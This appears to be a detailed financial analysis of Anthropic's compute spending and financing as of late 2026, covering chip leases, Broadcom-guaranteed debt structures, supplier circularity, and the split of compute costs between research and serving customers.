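Few AI companies use as many kinds of chip as Anthropic. Code for one kind generally won't run efficiently on another, and often won't run at all. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon each supply their own software for turning a model's calculations into instructions for their chips. Engineers also write parts of the code by hand to make it run faster on a particular chip, and they have to redo much of that work for each new kind.

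Anthropic told investors that it had built a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which chips and cloud provider run each job. It covers Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs. According to Forlini, the company said the software was the product of "years of significant investment" and that it lowered costs and reduced dependence on any one supplier.

Published accounts don't explain how the software chooses a chip for each job. In general, a system like this needs each model to run on every kind of chip, and it needs measurements of each chip's speed and cost on each job. It can then send each job to the cheapest suitable machine that is free. A job that needs a lot of memory might go to one kind of chip, and a large batch of work that nobody needs until morning might go to whatever is idle.

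Inference is easier to move between types of chips than training because a company serves a model by running many separate copies, each on a fairly small group of chips. If Trainium capacity becomes scarce, Anthropic can start more copies on TPUs and send new requests there. A large training run requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly over fast connections. Engineers can save the model partway through and resume training on other hardware, but they have to adapt the training code and check that small differences in how the chips do arithmetic haven't changed the results.

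This flexibility helps when a data center fails or a delivery is late, if there are spare chips elsewhere. It should also help Anthropic negotiate new contracts, since suppliers know it could take its work to a competitor. Smaller research jobs are easier to move than a large training run, so the software probably helps with much of the research computing too.

If Anthropic moves work from Amazon to Google, it still has to pay Amazon the minimum in the contract they have already signed. The move saves money only on spending above that minimum.

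The commitments are also concentrated in TPUs, which account for just over half of the roughly $800 billion added up above, counting Google's cloud contract, the Broadcom leases and the later TPU capacity. Nvidia chips make up a little under a third, Trainium about 14%, and AMD 2% or 3%. The SpaceX contracts are almost half of the Nvidia share, and SpaceX can cancel them too. Without them, TPUs would be around 60% of the total. If Google or Broadcom delivered late, Anthropic could not quickly find other chips for that much work, whatever software it used.

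Google, Amazon and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might gain "insight" into its business that they could use in planning their own. Being able to switch between them makes the first problem less serious, but using all three means that three competitors learn something about Anthropic's plans instead of one.

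All four kinds of chip depend on TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes the main processors for Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD. If a war or an earthquake stopped its factories, Anthropic could keep using the machines already installed, but deliveries of all four kinds would be at risk at once. As of October 2026, most of the capacity Anthropic had promised to pay for had yet to arrive.

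## Anthropic Direct: leased chips, and suppliers that also lend and invest

The $161.2 billion of chip rent in the October totals belongs to Anthropic Direct, a program in which Anthropic leases chips and data center buildings separately instead of renting ready-to-use computing capacity from a cloud provider. Anthropic told investors it expected Direct to take a growing share of its compute spending and to bring "long-term economic advantages", according to Forlini. Direct should also make the company less dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

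### Who provides what

A developer finds the land, arranges the power supply and builds the data center. Anthropic signs a lease before the building is finished, in some cases for 20 years, and the developer can borrow against that lease to pay for construction. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, quotes Anthropic's aim as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". Accelerators are AI chips, so Anthropic can reserve a building years before it commits to the larger expense of the chips.

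Fluidstack, the partner in the $50 billion plan of November 2025, develops and operates data centers for Anthropic. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, places the first sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. A lease with TeraWulf, which began as a bitcoin miner, seems to be a similar arrangement. According to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the lease runs for 20 years and covers about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028.

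Anthropic leases the chips too. In the main deals so far, investors set up a separate company that borrows money, buys Google's TPUs from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. The chips go into buildings that Anthropic has already leased. Its chip leases with Broadcom last five years.

It is unclear whether Anthropic then has a right to buy the chips or keep renting them, because reports on the Broadcom leases describe only what happens if it stops paying. In an ordinary equipment lease, the chips would go back to the owner, who could sell them, rent them to someone else or offer to extend the lease. A 20-year building lease would still have up to 15 years to run, so Anthropic would need to fill the building with new chips, find another tenant or pay for empty space.

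Forlini dates the first Direct agreements to around 30 September 2026, which is too late. Anthropic and Broadcom arranged financing for a chip lease in March, and by 30 June Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from $50.2 billion at the end of 2025. If the $321.4 billion includes the $161.2 billion for Broadcom's chips, about $160 billion is for other leases, probably mostly of buildings. Reporters' totals in October left out nearly all of that $160 billion.

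### Cost and risk compared with a cloud provider

The rent on the Broadcom chips is $125.2 billion over five years before interest, or about $25 billion a year. If the rent covers 3.5 gigawatts, the five-year total is about $36 billion per gigawatt, or $46 billion with interest.

22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, estimates that Nscale and Lambda charge about $16 million a year for each megawatt of computing with Nvidia's newest chips. It puts a "powered shell", a building with electricity but no chips, at $2 million. Adding the chip rent to the price of the shell makes the two prices roughly comparable.

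| Yearly cost per megawatt | Rented from Nscale or Lambda | Anthropic Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, including interest | Included | About $9.2 million |
| Building and power connection | Included | About $2 million |
| Electricity, assuming $70 per megawatt-hour | Probably included | About $0.6 million |
| Total | About $16 million | About $11.8 million |

On these numbers, Direct is about a quarter cheaper before the operator's fee. Some of that saving may come from using Google's chips instead of Nvidia's, and Anthropic could also use Google's chips by renting more TPUs from Google Cloud. Google Cloud's TPU price would make a fairer comparison, but neither company has published it. Direct probably saves money because it cuts out the cloud provider's profit, but outsiders can't tell how much.

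In return, Anthropic takes on risks that a cloud provider would normally carry. Cloud customers usually don't pay for undelivered capacity. With separate leases, the chips could arrive before the building has power, and Anthropic might owe rent on machines it can't switch on. A cloud provider can also offer idle chips to thousands of other customers, while Anthropic would have to find someone to rent them. If a much better chip comes out two years into a five-year lease, Anthropic still owes three years of rent on the old ones.

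Anthropic warned that certain defaults could make a large part of its rent due at once, according to a Reuters story published by KSL, *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

### Power and the generator order

Direct also makes Anthropic responsible for more of its electricity supply. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal* (2026), the company's amendment of 2 November described access to power as a limit on data center expansion in several markets, including the United States, because new power plants, transmission lines and grid connections can take years.

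Some planned sites will burn natural gas to generate their own electricity. Anthropic will pay the fuel bill, with no cap, under agreements that in some cases last 20 years and become more expensive every year. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data center company's power contract and publicly promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause.

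The uncapped fuel bill is probably a smaller risk than it sounds. At a gas price of $4 per million British thermal units, a one-gigawatt site running at full draw would burn roughly $300 million of gas a year. If the price tripled, Anthropic would pay another $600 million a year. Renting the site's chips would cost about $7 billion a year, before interest.

In early November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had taken over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators in a $3.4 billion deal. OnePWR Solutions, a Texas company, had ordered them from Caterpillar about two years earlier. Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, then decided to take over the orders, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic斥资34亿美元采购1.7GW燃气发电设备保障数据中心供电* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. The deal dates from late September and includes engineering and construction services, and the generators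 will be delivered over the next two years. Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, calls it the largest purchase of power generation equipment by an AI company.

Neither Anthropic nor OnePWR has confirmed the deal, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* puts the normal wait for such equipment at six years. The price works out to $2 billion per gigawatt, just over three months' rent on a gigawatt of chips. If the generators let Anthropic switch on a finished data center even four months sooner, that alone could justify the price.

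### The $35 billion chip deal

The first large chip lease went through a special-purpose company, a business set up only to own one set of assets and the debts that paid for them. In early June 2026, reports put the deal at about $36 billion, and on 4 June Smalera found no public confirmation that it had closed. On 6 June, Bloomberg reported that the deal had closed at $35 billion, according to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易* on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. Broadcom (2026) announced the deal on 9 June with Apollo and Blackstone, the two investment firms that led the financing. The amounts differ mainly because the largest layer of debt shrank from $25 billion to $24 billion.

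Atlas SP Partners, a unit of Apollo, set up the special-purpose company and put in $0.8 billion. The company borrowed the rest from investors, bought more than a gigawatt of TPUs and leased them to Anthropic for use at Fluidstack's sites. The company uses Anthropic's rent to pay interest and repay the investors. The chips' remaining value gives the investors some further protection.

The debt has three layers, with terms that 董 and Quartz describe in the same way.

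| Source of money | Amount | Interest | Does Broadcom protect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes, mainly from banks | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 notes, from insurers and similar investors | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Atlas SP's own money | $0.8 billion | None fixed | No |

If Anthropic stops paying for long enough, the special-purpose company sells the chips. If the sale doesn't raise enough to repay the A1 and A2 investors, Broadcom must cover the shortfall, up to about $29 billion. For example, if the company still owed those investors $25 billion and the used chips sold for $10 billion, Broadcom would pay $15 billion, and the B investors and Atlas would probably get nothing from the sale.

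Because of this guarantee, the A1 and A2 investors are relying on Broadcom's credit at least as much as on Anthropic's, so they accepted low interest. The 8.5% rate on the B notes is closer to what investors charge for relying on Anthropic's credit, although part of it compensates them for being repaid after the other lenders.

### A larger deal and a doubtful credit rating

A second deal followed in October. *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (Chang, 2026) described a plan, code-named Project North Star, to raise $60 billion for about 1.5 gigawatts of TPUs. Blackstone funds would lend $9 billion of that, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic offers Blackstone double-digit yield on chip financing*, which cites the Financial Times. On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, the lenders announced the deal at $63 billion, with deliveries starting in 2027.

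The structure resembles June's. Lenders with first claim on the chips will provide about $43.5 billion, which Broadcom will protect. Blackstone's loan ranks behind theirs and carries a return of more than 10%, compared with 8.5% for the unprotected notes in June. Investors seem to have become more cautious about Anthropic's credit, or about chip financing generally, even as the company prepared to sell shares.

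On 30 October EconoTimes' *FT* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Blackstone had told investors Anthropic might receive a credit rating below investment grade after its listing. Blackstone had previously expected an investment-grade rating. This was a lender's forecast, not a rating agency's decision, but Kroll Bond Rating Agency had already rated Anthropic BB+ in June, one notch below investment grade.

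Many insurers and pension funds limit how much debt they hold below that line. With a lower rating, Anthropic would have fewer possible lenders and would probably depend more on guarantees from companies such as Broadcom.

Broadcom's ability to keep giving such guarantees is also limited. Its protection in the two deals could reach about $72.5 billion, compared with the roughly $115 billion of AI chip revenue it expects in its 2027 financial year. Broadcom is very unlikely to lose the full amount, because used chips would have to be worth almost nothing soon after delivery. But a downturn that left Anthropic unable to pay would probably lower chip prices too. Moody's, another rating agency, warned that Broadcom's risk would increase if it backed several such deals in a short time, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. Campbell and Pau consider the June guarantee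 a bigger gamble than the financing Nvidia offers its customers, because Broadcom has less money than Nvidia.

In the leaked draft, Broadcom's equipment seemed to cost $46 billion per gigawatt, much more than AMD's. The June deal comes to at most $35 billion per gigawatt and the October deal to about $42 billion, before interest. The Broadcom figure was therefore probably about right, and the AMD figure is harder to explain.

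### Up to $77 billion from Broadcom, Google and Amazon

Anthropic's suppliers have also offered it money directly. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. The conditions differ, and Anthropic can't draw on any of the three just because it is short of cash.

Broadcom's $42 billion arrangement lets Anthropic postpone rent by giving Broadcom a convertible note for the amount of a quarterly bill instead of paying it in cash. Broadcom does not provide any cash itself. The notes could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion, and Anthropic did not expect to issue any before its listing.

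Rijo reports that the notes Anthropic issues to postpone rent carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if they are issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of paying it in cash. A $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9%, or $1.9 billion at 13%.

Broadcom could convert the notes into Anthropic shares, which would leave existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company. Anthropic has also had to deposit cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit. In a serious default, Anthropic might not be able to use the notes to pay the rent that suddenly came due. The notes would therefore help much more with a temporary cash shortage than if the business were failing.

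Google's and Amazon's amounts are investments. Google can make its investment conditional on Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon's depends on how much computing capacity comes into use. Neither set of targets is public. In April, Google had offered up to $30 billion beyond its first payment and Amazon up to $20 billion. The prospectus gives lower amounts, which may be what was left after further payments, but Forlini doesn't explain the difference.

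The money from Google that depends on high revenue would not arrive if sales were disappointing, which is when Anthropic would need it most. Amazon's condition is less of a problem in that respect, although a delay in delivering chips could also delay the investment meant to help pay for them.

### Whether the financing is circular

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each sell computing to Anthropic, own part of it, buy its models and compete with it. Critics of such arrangements say a supplier can create its own sales by giving a customer the money to buy from it.

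Suppose Amazon buys $1 of new Anthropic shares. Anthropic spends the dollar on Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon records $1 of cloud revenue. If providing the computing costs Amazon 60 cents, Amazon also records 40 cents of profit. Amazon has its dollar back, less the 60 cents, and owns $1 of Anthropic shares, so in effect it has paid for the shares with computing.

This can be a sensible trade, since Anthropic gets computing and Amazon gets shares that may become valuable. The risk is that investors treat the dollar of revenue as evidence that outside customers want AI. They may then value both companies more highly, which makes it easier for Anthropic to raise more money and for Amazon to justify building more data centers. If demand turns out to be weak, both companies take losses at the same time.

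Amazon would be especially exposed to this. It valued its holdings in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, more than twice the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend with it, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A crisis at Anthropic would reduce the value of that stake and threaten Amazon's cloud revenue.

The suppliers have less formal control than the size of their stakes suggests. According to the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, its nonvoting shares belong mainly to "strategic business partners". Amazon's holding is capped at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. The suppliers' influence comes mostly from their contracts and from the chips Anthropic can't easily get elsewhere.

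The amounts going each way show how much of the spending the suppliers could be funding themselves.

| Supplier | Money it has put in or may put in | Anthropic's promised payments | Share the supplier could be funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to $33 billion | At least $110 billion | 30% |
| Google | Up to $40 billion under the April 2026 plan | At least $121.3 billion | 33% |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion in postponed rent | $125.2 billion before interest | 34% |

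These are upper limits, calculated as if each supplier provides everything it has offered and Anthropic spends all of it with that supplier. They exclude Google's smaller, earlier investments. Even at these limits, at least two thirds of the payments to each company must come from customers or from other investors and lenders.

Broadcom's guarantees add a circularity that the table doesn't show. Broadcom gets paid when the special-purpose company buys its chips, and the sale counts towards Broadcom's growth. But if Anthropic defaults, even years later, Broadcom may have to return much of that money to the lenders.

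Outside lenders share the risk. An insurer that bought A2 notes in the June deal depends for repayment on Anthropic's rent, the resale price of a specialised chip and Broadcom's guarantee, and all three could weaken in the same downturn. In a Reuters story on KSL, Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co described "quite a concentrated bet" that two companies, presumably Anthropic and OpenAI, would earn enough revenue to support all the financing.

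The best reply is that customers outside the loop have paid for most of Anthropic's computing so far. In the second quarter of 2026, it had $11.6 billion of revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it on hand. It had used up only about $10 billion of investors' money since its founding, so at most that much can have gone around the loop and stayed with the suppliers. The customers featured in its prospectus include Walmart, Lilly and Verizon, none of which rents chips to Anthropic.

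This answer is strong for the period up to mid-2026, except that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also customers, and published accounts of the filing don't show how much of the revenue comes from their own use of Claude. The answer is weaker for the years ahead. Rent on the Broadcom chips alone will average about $25 billion a year before interest, while Anthropic's entire computing bill was running at about $18 billion a year in the first half of 2026. If revenue from outside customers doesn't grow enough to cover the difference, Anthropic will have to spend its cash or rely more on its suppliers' money, which will make the charge of circularity much harder to answer.

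## How the computing bill divides between research and customers

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. About a quarter went to running Claude for paying customers, and most of the rest went to developing new models. The company has to recover that research spending later, from revenue from the new models.

### What the published figures include

Downing reported that most of the $8.9 billion went to research and development, with less than a third estimated to serve customers.

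The exact compute total was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Subtracting the $2.4 billion cost of revenue that Kahn reported gives a closer estimate. Kahn's $9.7 billion for research covers more than compute, and the last row of the table gives an estimate of the non-compute portion.

| First half of 2026 | Amount | Share of compute bill |
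|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.9 billion | 100% |
| Cost of revenue, treated as all compute | $2.4 billion | 27% |
| Remaining compute, mostly research | $6.5 billion | 73% |
| Research costs other than compute ($9.7 billion minus $6.5 billion) | $3.2 billion | Not compute |

The 27% figure is consistent with Downing's "less than a third", but it is only an estimate because cost of revenue usually includes expenses besides compute, such as payment fees and customer support. If those came to $500 million, the share for customers would drop to about 21%.

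The last row is a rough check on the others. Anthropic's entire staff, including people in sales, law and finance, cost $3.15 billion, so salaries alone can't explain the $3.2 billion of other research costs. Research probably also includes costs such as contractors and training data, or else part of the $2.4 billion wasn't compute. Neither would change the overall split much.

The split changed substantially in a year. Kahn reports that cost of revenue rose 135%, which implies it was about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, or 44% of that period's compute spending. The remaining compute spending grew fivefold, from $1.3 billion to $6.5 billion.

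Revenue grew 14-fold over the same year, so the cost of serving customers fell from about 88 cents to 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Published accounts of the filing don't explain why it fell so steeply. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, lists ways to lower these costs, including more efficient models, fuller use of the chips and caching, which avoids processing the same text twice. Anthropic may also have changed how it divides the cost of shared chips between customers and research.

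### Free users, staff and safety research

None of the published accounts gives a separate amount for free users, for Anthropic's own use of Claude or for safety research.

A company can count the cost of serving free users as cost of revenue or, because some of them will later subscribe, as a marketing expense. If Anthropic counts it as cost of revenue, it is already part of the 27%.

If Anthropic treats free users' compute as a marketing expense, that compute cost at most $1.7 billion in the first half. Operating expenses were about $17.0 billion, and subtracting cost of revenue and research leaves $4.9 billion. Sales, marketing and partnerships, which Franzen's breakdown lists separately from compute, accounted for $3.2 billion of that, leaving $1.7 billion. Free users' compute should have cost much less, because the $1.7 billion also had to cover administrative staff, lawyers and offices.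 Even if it cost the full $1.7 billion, research would still be 54% of all compute spending.

Anthropic's employees also use Claude in their work, for example to write code. Companies normally record such costs with the work they support, so an engineer's use would count as research and a salesperson's as sales. This use may be growing quickly. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) measures how much OpenAI's researchers use AI agents that write code, valuing that use at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Those prices are probably well above what the computing costs OpenAI, but that doesn't affect the growth rate. If Anthropic's researchers work in a similar way, a growing share of its "research compute" goes to running finished models for staff rather than to training.

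Safety work is even harder to separate, and the filing's totals can't show how much of Anthropic's computing goes to it. Experiments on why a model deceives people, or on how to train it to refuse dangerous requests, would normally count as research and development. But a program that checks whether customers are asking for help with weapons runs every time someone uses Claude, so its cost belongs with serving customers. Training a model to follow instructions reliably serves two purposes, because it makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

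### One set of chips for both purposes

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, whose staff use Claude mainly during working hours. A company with such customers needs enough chips for its busiest hour, which leaves some spare at night and on weekends. Researchers can use the spare chips for tests and small experiments, but not easily for large training runs, which need chips around the clock.

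When researchers and customers share chips, how the bill is split between them is partly a matter of convention. Suppose a company rents 1,000 chips at $1 an hour each, or $24,000 a day. Customers use 900 chips for the 12 hours of daytime and 300 for the 12 hours of night, and researchers use the rest.

Customers then use 14,400 chip-hours and researchers use 9,600. If accountants divide the bill by hours of use, research is 40% of it. But if the company stopped all research, it would still need 900 chips to serve customers at the busiest hours, so it would save only $2,400 a day, or 10% of the bill.

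Anthropic's research uses too much compute to run only on spare chips, but customers' share of use could still understate the share of chips needed to serve them. If customers' peak demand were twice the average, serving them would take about 54% of the chips, even though they accounted for only 27% of use. Stopping all research would then save at most 46% of the bill, rather than the 73% one might infer from the accounts. It would save less at first, because Anthropic has already committed to paying for much of the capacity.

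Published accounts don't explain how Anthropic divides the cost of shared chips, or where it records the cost of idle ones. The split can also change from quarter to quarter for reasons that have little to do with strategy. When a large training run ends, for example, the company can use the same chips to serve customers, which shifts some of the cost from research to customers.

### Revenue and compute, quarter by quarter

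Anthropic defines "compute efficiency" as its revenue divided by its total compute expense. Tully put it at 2.08 for the second quarter of 2026. A year and a half earlier, the company had spent far more on compute than it received in revenue.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute expense | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.39 billion | $0.57 |
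| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.05 billion | $0.68 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | About $2.96 billion | $0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | $2.08 |

Several of these figures come from subtraction or division. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported revenue of $376 million for the first quarter of 2025 and $2.51 of compute spending per dollar of revenue. Fortune (2026) published revenue for the second quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, from documents Bloomberg had seen. The third-quarter figures are Sacra's totals for the first nine months of 2025 minus the first two quarters, and fourth-quarter revenue is Sacra's full-year revenue minus those nine months.

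The fourth-quarter compute figure is the least certain. Tully gives the ratio as 0.69 but also writes that Anthropic earned 67 cents per dollar of compute. The table uses 0.69; 0.67 would raise the compute expense by less than $100 million. The figure for the second quarter of 2025 is more certain, because Parekh's report that compute grew 300% in the following year gives the same $1.39 billion.

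Over these six quarters, revenue grew about 31-fold and compute about sixfold. Parekh reports that Anthropic made its first operating profit of the period, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. The ratio fell to 1.72 in the third quarter.

Critics who called the business unsustainable were right about the earlier quarters. Ed Zitron's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* drew on sources who knew Anthropic's Amazon bills and argued that the company spent well over 100% of its revenue with Amazon alone. The table shows that total compute spending exceeded revenue in every quarter of 2025. In 2026, however, sales grew much faster than compute spending.

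The ratio is useful because it counts all compute, so the company can't improve it by moving costs between research and customers. But a higher ratio isn't always a good sign. A company that cut its research in half would look more efficient immediately, even if its models then fell behind. A chip shortage can also raise the ratio, because a company that can't rent more capacity may raise prices or ration use while its bill stays the same. Anthropic was short of capacity in the spring of 2026, which may have raised its second-quarter figure.

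Revenue also includes money that Anthropic doesn't keep. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group. The ratio for the first half of 2026 was 1.82. Subtracting all $3.2 billion of sales, marketing and partnership costs from revenue would lower it to 1.47, but that subtracts too much, because some of the money was spent on advertising and other things.

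The ratio is easy to confuse with gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering what customers bought. Cost of revenue of $2.4 billion implies a gross margin of about 85% in the first half. Also subtracting sales, marketing and partnership costs leaves 66% of revenue. Subtracting all computing costs from revenue, but none of those selling costs, leaves 45%.

Before Anthropic published its filing, PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, used compute data to estimate a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. At that margin, and with the revenue Anthropic later reported, serving customers would have cost $6.5 billion, more than Anthropic's entire compute bill for the quarter. PitchBook had probably counted research compute as a cost of serving customers, and it had also expected a slightly worse quarter.

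### Is research an investment?

US accounting rules require companies to record nearly all research and development as an expense when they spend the money. If Anthropic trains a model in March and starts selling it in June, most of the training cost reduces its profit before the first sale. By contrast, it would spread the cost of building an office over the years it used the building.

People who see research compute as an investment say that expensing it immediately makes a growing AI company look less profitable than it is. They argue that a model will earn money after its training ends, so the cost of training it should count against those later sales. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million. Without the $6.5 billion of compute that mostly went to research, it would have had an operating profit of about $5.9 billion.

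The opposing view is that this spending is a running cost, like rent or wages, because Anthropic can't keep its customers without it. Sacra describes companies that use both Claude and OpenAI's models and move work between them as new releases change which is better. An older model could lose much of its business within months. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic argues that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its research.

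Both sides agree that research must come before sales. They disagree mainly about how long a model brings in revenue after release and how much of the research remains useful for the next model. Techniques, training data and software tools often carry over, so writing off all research along with the model it produced would understate the research's value.

Treating research as a running cost is safer for judging whether Anthropic can pay its bills, because the company has to repeat the spending for as long as it competes, and the amount has been growing. Treating research as an investment is better for judging whether each model was worth making, provided the cost includes failed experiments as well as the final training run.

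Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, found that final training runs used less than half of the research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments and other development work used the rest. The two Chinese companies had to publish their accounts before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI matched each company's spending with the models the company released about three months later, since most of the computing for a model happens before its release.

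### How long a model has to sell

Suppose a company spends $3.6 billion developing a model, including $900 million for the final training run. The model then brings in $1 billion a month. The company spends $200 million of that on serving customers, and another $200 million goes to cloud partners and sales staff, leaving $600 million a month to recover the development cost.

| Months before a successor replaces it | Left after serving and selling costs | Profit or loss after development |
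|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion loss |
| 6 | $3.6 billion | None |
| 9 | $5.4 billion | $1.8 billion profit |
| 12 | $7.2 billion | $3.6 billion profit |

The company would recover the cost of the final training run alone in six weeks, which shows how misleading it is to quote the price of a training run as the cost of a model. If a price war cut the monthly $600 million to $300 million, the model would need to sell for a year to recover its full cost.

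Suppose the model sells for nine months while the company spends $10.8 billion developing a successor. The old model makes a $1.8 billion profit over its life. But in those nine months the company takes in $5.4 billion after serving and selling costs and spends twice that on research, so its accounts show a $5.4 billion loss.

Supporters of the investment view mean this situation when they say that every model can be profitable while the company loses money. This works only if sales keep growing. If the successor also lasts nine months, it has to bring in $1.2 billion a month after serving and selling costs to break even, twice as much as the old model. If it brings in only $600 million a month, the company loses $5.4 billion on it.

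Development costs triple in the example, which is close to Anthropic's recent pace. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's total compute expense had grown about fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million. At that rate, spending nearly triples in nine months.

It is less clear how long Anthropic's models last. In late October 2026 Mowshowitz discussed customers' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, three versions of one of Anthropic's main models, and by November Sacra listed Opus 5.5 as the current version. This suggests that a version stays current for months rather than years. But versions with similar numbers probably share much of their training, so the research behind them may earn money for longer than any single release.

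Epoch AI applied the same calculation to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It counted all of OpenAI's revenue from August to December, about $6 billion, because customers buy access to a group of models together. Inference cost about $4 billion, leaving $2 billion before staff and other costs. In a copy of the study that Cobazpost (2026) reposted, gross profit is about $3 billion, perhaps because Epoch AI later revised its estimates.

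The study estimated OpenAI's research and development spending at $16 billion in 2025, or about $6.7 billion for five months. Gross profit of $2 billion to $3 billion would cover less than half of the five-month figure. Epoch AI did not assign GPT-5 an exact share of the $16 billion because there is no good way to decide how much of the work on earlier reasoning models and failed experiments should count towards it.

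Anthropic's position was much better in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue covered all of its compute, including research on models it had not yet released. Whether those models will pay for themselves depends on later sales.

### OpenAI's split

OpenAI has not published an equivalent filing, so its split between research and customers has to come from leaks and outside estimates. For 2024, Epoch AI used press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute, with the cost of the research compute spread over several years. Epoch AI separately put research and development compute at about $5 billion for 2024 and a projected $9 billion for 2025. The $5 billion is $1 billion more than the training and research figures combined, probably because it counts the research compute in full.

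More evidence for 2025 comes from OpenAI's audited accounts, which leaked through Zitron and were verified by the Financial Times. Cape Fear Advisors reports that OpenAI had $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, nearly half of which went to Microsoft. The blog Jason vs the Noise (2026) puts research and development payments to Microsoft at $10.59 billion and suggests that most of this was for infrastructure. That is close to Epoch AI's projection.

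Two methods give similar estimates of what OpenAI spent on serving users in 2025. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. Subtracting research leaves $6 billion to $8 billion. The GPT-5 study gives a slightly higher figure of nearly $9 billion, based on $4 billion of inference for $6 billion of revenue and the assumption that inference costs followed revenue through the year.

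| Company and period | Research compute | Compute for serving users | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4 billion to $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 69% to 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $9 billion to $10.6 billion | $6 billion to $9 billion | 51% to 63% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Up to $1.3 billion | About $1.0 billion | Up to 56% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Up to $6.5 billion | About $2.4 billion | Up to 73% |

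Anthropic and OpenAI both seem to have spent more than half of their compute on research in each period. The share fell at OpenAI between 2024 and 2025 and rose at Anthropic a year later, but the estimates are too rough to draw firm conclusions from this difference. The estimates also cover different periods, and no comparable split for OpenAI in 2026 has appeared.

Free users make the comparison harder, because OpenAI's inference estimates include them and Anthropic's $2.4 billion may not. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, according to Sacra, while Anthropic has concentrated on businesses.

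Free users can explain only part of the gap in serving costs. OpenAI spent about 67 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue in late 2025, compared with Anthropic's 15 cents in the first half of 2026. Adding the maximum of $1.7 billion for free users would raise Anthropic's figure to only 25 cents. The rest of the gap may come from higher prices or more efficient models at Anthropic, or from the difference in dates, since OpenAI's costs per dollar of revenue may also have been lower by 2026. It could also reflect how each company divides the cost of shared chips between research and customers, which neither has explained publicly.

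## Why Anthropic says it must commit before demand is known

Anthropic spends most of its compute on developing models, and it has promised to pay for far more compute without knowing how much it will sell. The company's prospectus describes investments "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance" (Collins, 2026, *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*). The phrase almost certainly refers mainly to compute, because the company's other purchases are far smaller than its roughly $800 billion of computing contracts. The word "compute" appears more than 580 times in the document (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*).

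Anthropic gives two main reasons for committing so much so early. Data centers take years to build, so it has to order them before it can know how much it will sell. It also expects AI to do much of the work of developing better AI, and it thinks a company that falls behind in doing this will lose to its rivals.

### Ordering years ahead

According to EconoTimes' summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic must book its computing years ahead, when it can only guess at future sales. If it books too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it books too much, its revenue may not cover the payments.

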